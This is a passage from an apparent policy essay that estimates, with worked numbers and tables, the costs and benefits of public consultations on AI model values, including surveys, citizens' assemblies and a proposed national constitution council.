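| 1% hear and gain 10 cents each | +1 | +1.2 | 0 | −2 | +0.2 |
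| 10% hear and gain 10 cents each | +1 | +12 | 0 | −2 | +11 |
| 1% hear and lose 10 cents each | +1 | −1.2 | 0 | −2 | −2.2 |
| 1% hear and gain 10 cents; defaults one cent better | +1 | +1.2 | +12 | −2 | +12.2 |
| 1% hear and gain 10 cents; defaults one cent worse | +1 | +1.2 | −12 | −2 | −11.8 |
| 10% hear and gain 10 cents; defaults one cent worse | +1 | +12 | −12 | −2 | −1 |

On these assumptions, the quality of the defaults matters far more than the benefits to participants. Each participant would have to gain $12,000 to make up for defaults that are one cent worse for each user.

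Onlookers can matter as much as the defaults if their gain averages at least one cent across all users. That happens if 10% of users hear of the exercise and gain 10 cents each, or if 1% hear of it and gain a dollar each. Neither seems likely for an ordinary consultation. Ten percent of ChatGPT's users is 120 million people, and a news story usually reaches that many only if it involves a scandal. Someone who reads one headline about a consultation may gain nothing she would notice, especially if the company did not follow the public's advice.

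The value of a change in the defaults is uncertain, and the good and bad possibilities cancel out only if they are equally likely. Suppose that public input will make the defaults either one cent better or one cent worse. If the chance of improvement is 54%, the expected gain is about $1 million, as much as all the participants gain. If it is 46%, the expected loss cancels their gain. The result therefore depends more on a person's opinion about whether the public would improve the values than on anything researchers have found about the participants.

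The evidence on how large these effects could be is thin but slightly encouraging. In Anthropic's experiment, public input reduced bias without worsening results on the other tests. OpenAI's figure of 80% agreement suggests that public input would leave many of its defaults roughly as they are. The remaining disagreements concern subjects such as political content, where a mistake could do real harm.

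A company can also reduce the risk of a bad change to the defaults by rejecting some proposals, as OpenAI did in its internal reviews, but this gives onlookers less reason to trust the process.

Improving the document improves the system only to the extent that training makes the system follow it. The Harvard Gazette reports that Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's in-house think tank, told a Harvard audience that Claude does not always follow its constitution. A change that would be worth one cent if Claude followed it fully may therefore be worth less in practice.

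The participants' gain is small next to the effect of changing the defaults, but it could still exceed the cost of the exercise. If a company lets people choose among defaults that it thinks equally good, the expected change in the defaults' value is close to zero, so the exercise is worthwhile if the participants gain more than it costs. An exercise that costs $2,000 per person and gives each a benefit worth $1,000 would not be worthwhile. An online version that costs $500 per person and gives half the benefit would break even.

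The participants' gain also matters more when a system has fewer users. With 100 million users, a change in the defaults worth one cent to each user is worth $1 million in total, the same as the gain to the 1,000 participants. Suppose instead that a school district has a tutoring system for 50,000 pupils and asks 100 parents, teachers and pupils to set its rules. A change in the rules worth one cent to each pupil is worth $500 in total, while a gain of $100 to each participant is worth $10,000. The change may well be worth more than one cent to each pupil, but it would have to be worth more than 20 cents to outweigh the participants' gain.

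### Depth and reach

Exercises that demand more of each participant usually involve fewer people. The examples below also differ in how much power they give the participants.

| Exercise | Participants | What each one does | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000 | Ranks answers to 5–20 prompts | OpenAI decides |
| Anthropic's public constitution | 1,002 | Votes on at least 30 statements | The most widely supported statements trained an experimental model |
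| Meta's chatbot forum | 1,545 | Discusses for a weekend | Advice |
| EU citizens' panel | About 150 | Attends three sessions over three months | Advice |
| People's AI Constitution Council (proposed) | 100 | Serves for two years after a three-month briefing | Sets a condition for federal contracts |

A survey can reach many people cheaply, but ranking a few answers on one's own is unlikely to change anyone much, so a survey's value comes mostly from what the company learns. A deliberative poll gives people more to do, and it can still be large. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that over 6,000 people in 32 countries took part in a forum on bullying in virtual reality. Even so, Meta's largest exercise had only about one participant for every 200,000 people who use ChatGPT each week.

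Frazier's proposed council goes furthest in depth and power. A lottery would select 100 people from across the United States, and experts from government and industry would prepare their training materials. The council would choose three constitutions, rather than write its own, from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would analyse the submissions and test how models trained on each one performed. To be eligible for certain federal contracts, a company would have to train its model on one of the three.

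Two years of such work could change a person more than a weekend does. But even if each member's gain were worth $50,000, the total would be only $5 million. If members served full-time and gave up work worth $80,000 a year, their time would cost $16 million. The council would therefore have to justify that cost through better AI values or its effect on everyone else. Its effect on everyone else might be substantial, because onlookers could see the consequences of its choices. The petitions would also involve people without seats, since anyone collecting 100,000 signatures has to explain the proposal many times.

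The council's mistakes could also spread widely. Frazier expects large firms and other users outside government to prefer models that meet the same standard. If so, three documents chosen by 100 people would affect many more users than the federal contracts cover, and any gain or loss in quality would be larger too.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would help decide how fast companies develop AI, which is a different question from what values a system should have. The argument relies on the "stag hunt", a game in which several hunters would all rather catch a stag than a hare. They can catch the stag if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave for a hare because he fears that the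 others will. Similarly, rival companies and countries might all prefer a slower race if each could be sure that the rest would slow down too.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the rivals need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all find credible, and they want the assembly to help provide that assurance. The people whose trust matters most are then a few executives and officials rather than a billion users, so M could be tiny and h enormous. Dal Bó's experiment gives this idea some support, since students who had voted for a fine cooperated more when their group had chosen it. But those students had voted themselves, and Landemore and Tang's assembly would have the harder task of reassuring governments and companies through the judgement of strangers.

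Community assemblies increase reach by holding many small meetings instead of one large one. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put these assemblies at the centre of international decisions about AI, was still designing a toolkit for them in September 2026. Rose lists several US projects, including a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and a series of panels in Utah. The EU panel also combined depth with reach. More than 500 local events accompanied its three sessions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

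Many small gains can add up. Suppose that 24,000 towns each hold an assembly of 50 people and that each person gains $200. The total is $240 million, or 20 cents per ChatGPT user, which is far more than a change in the defaults worth one cent per user. Each assembly produces $10,000 in gains, so it is worth holding only if it costs less than $10,000. A town hall with volunteers could cost less than that if the members valued their own time at very little.

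These towns would mostly be deciding how their own schools, libraries and police should use AI, so their combined gain is no reason to give them influence over ChatGPT's defaults. If the meetings also sent proposals to OpenAI, that step would need its own benefits to justify it.

### What public input costs

OpenAI gave its ten teams grants of $100,000 each. A $100,000 project with 1,000 participants would cost $100 per person. Their time, valued at $20 an hour for a 16-hour weekend, would add $320 each. Recruitment is expensive too. To get 1,545 people into Meta's chatbot forum, the polling company interviewed about 16,000, of whom a third said they were interested.

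Slow processes also delay whatever improvement they produce. Meta's chatbot forum took place in October 2023, and the results came out in April 2024. If the public's advice makes the defaults worth one cent more per user each year, a six-month delay costs ChatGPT's users $6 million. A company can avoid holding up a release by publishing provisional values and changing them later. Delay can also be a benefit when a new system may be dangerous, which is partly why Landemore and Tang want an assembly.

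Delay matters more if the answers go out of date. Many of the teams OpenAI funded found that people's views often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. AI systems change quickly too. Frazier would keep each constitution in force for two years, but would let the government's testing body call the council back if new capabilities made the constitution inadequate.

Another drawback is the risk of capture, in which somebody bends the exercise to serve their own interests. Eight of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that outsiders' input could conflict with the company's commercial interests. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

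Companies can influence the results of public input in many ways without falsifying any answers. OpenAI picked the prompts, and Meta picked the four countries. Anthropic's researchers started their Polis exercise with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by the company's existing constitution, although they doubt that this affected the result much. Whoever selects the experts or writes the briefing material has similar influence. An independent committee vetted the briefings for Meta's forum, which reduces the risk of steering, but Meta still chose the subject.

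Outsiders can capture an exercise as well. Under Frazier's plan, a trade association or a well-funded campaign would find it easier to collect 100,000 signatures than a group of parents would. Volunteers can also skew the result without meaning to. Some of the teams that OpenAI funded found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. A company that treated these people's approval as the public's would overestimate how popular its values are.

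Most of the harm from capture is worse values, which ΔQ already covers, so C should not include it again.

People may also be disappointed when a company sets their advice aside, even for a good reason. Huang and colleagues dropped the proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of reporting anything, but the person who suggested it might still feel ignored. In one OpenAI team's sessions, a small group always thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting led to a policy they strongly opposed.

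If 100 of the 1,000 participants in the ChatGPT example each lost $500 instead of gaining $1,000, the participants' total gain would fall from $1 million to $850,000. The loss would be much larger if news spread that the company had ignored its own consultation. If 1% of users heard this and each lost 10 cents, they would lose $1.2 million in total, more than the participants gained.

A company can reduce disappointment by saying at the start which kinds of proposals it cannot accept, and by giving a reason for each one it rejects. Replying to all 1,127 statements in Anthropic's exercise, at 15 minutes each, would take one person about 280 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work.
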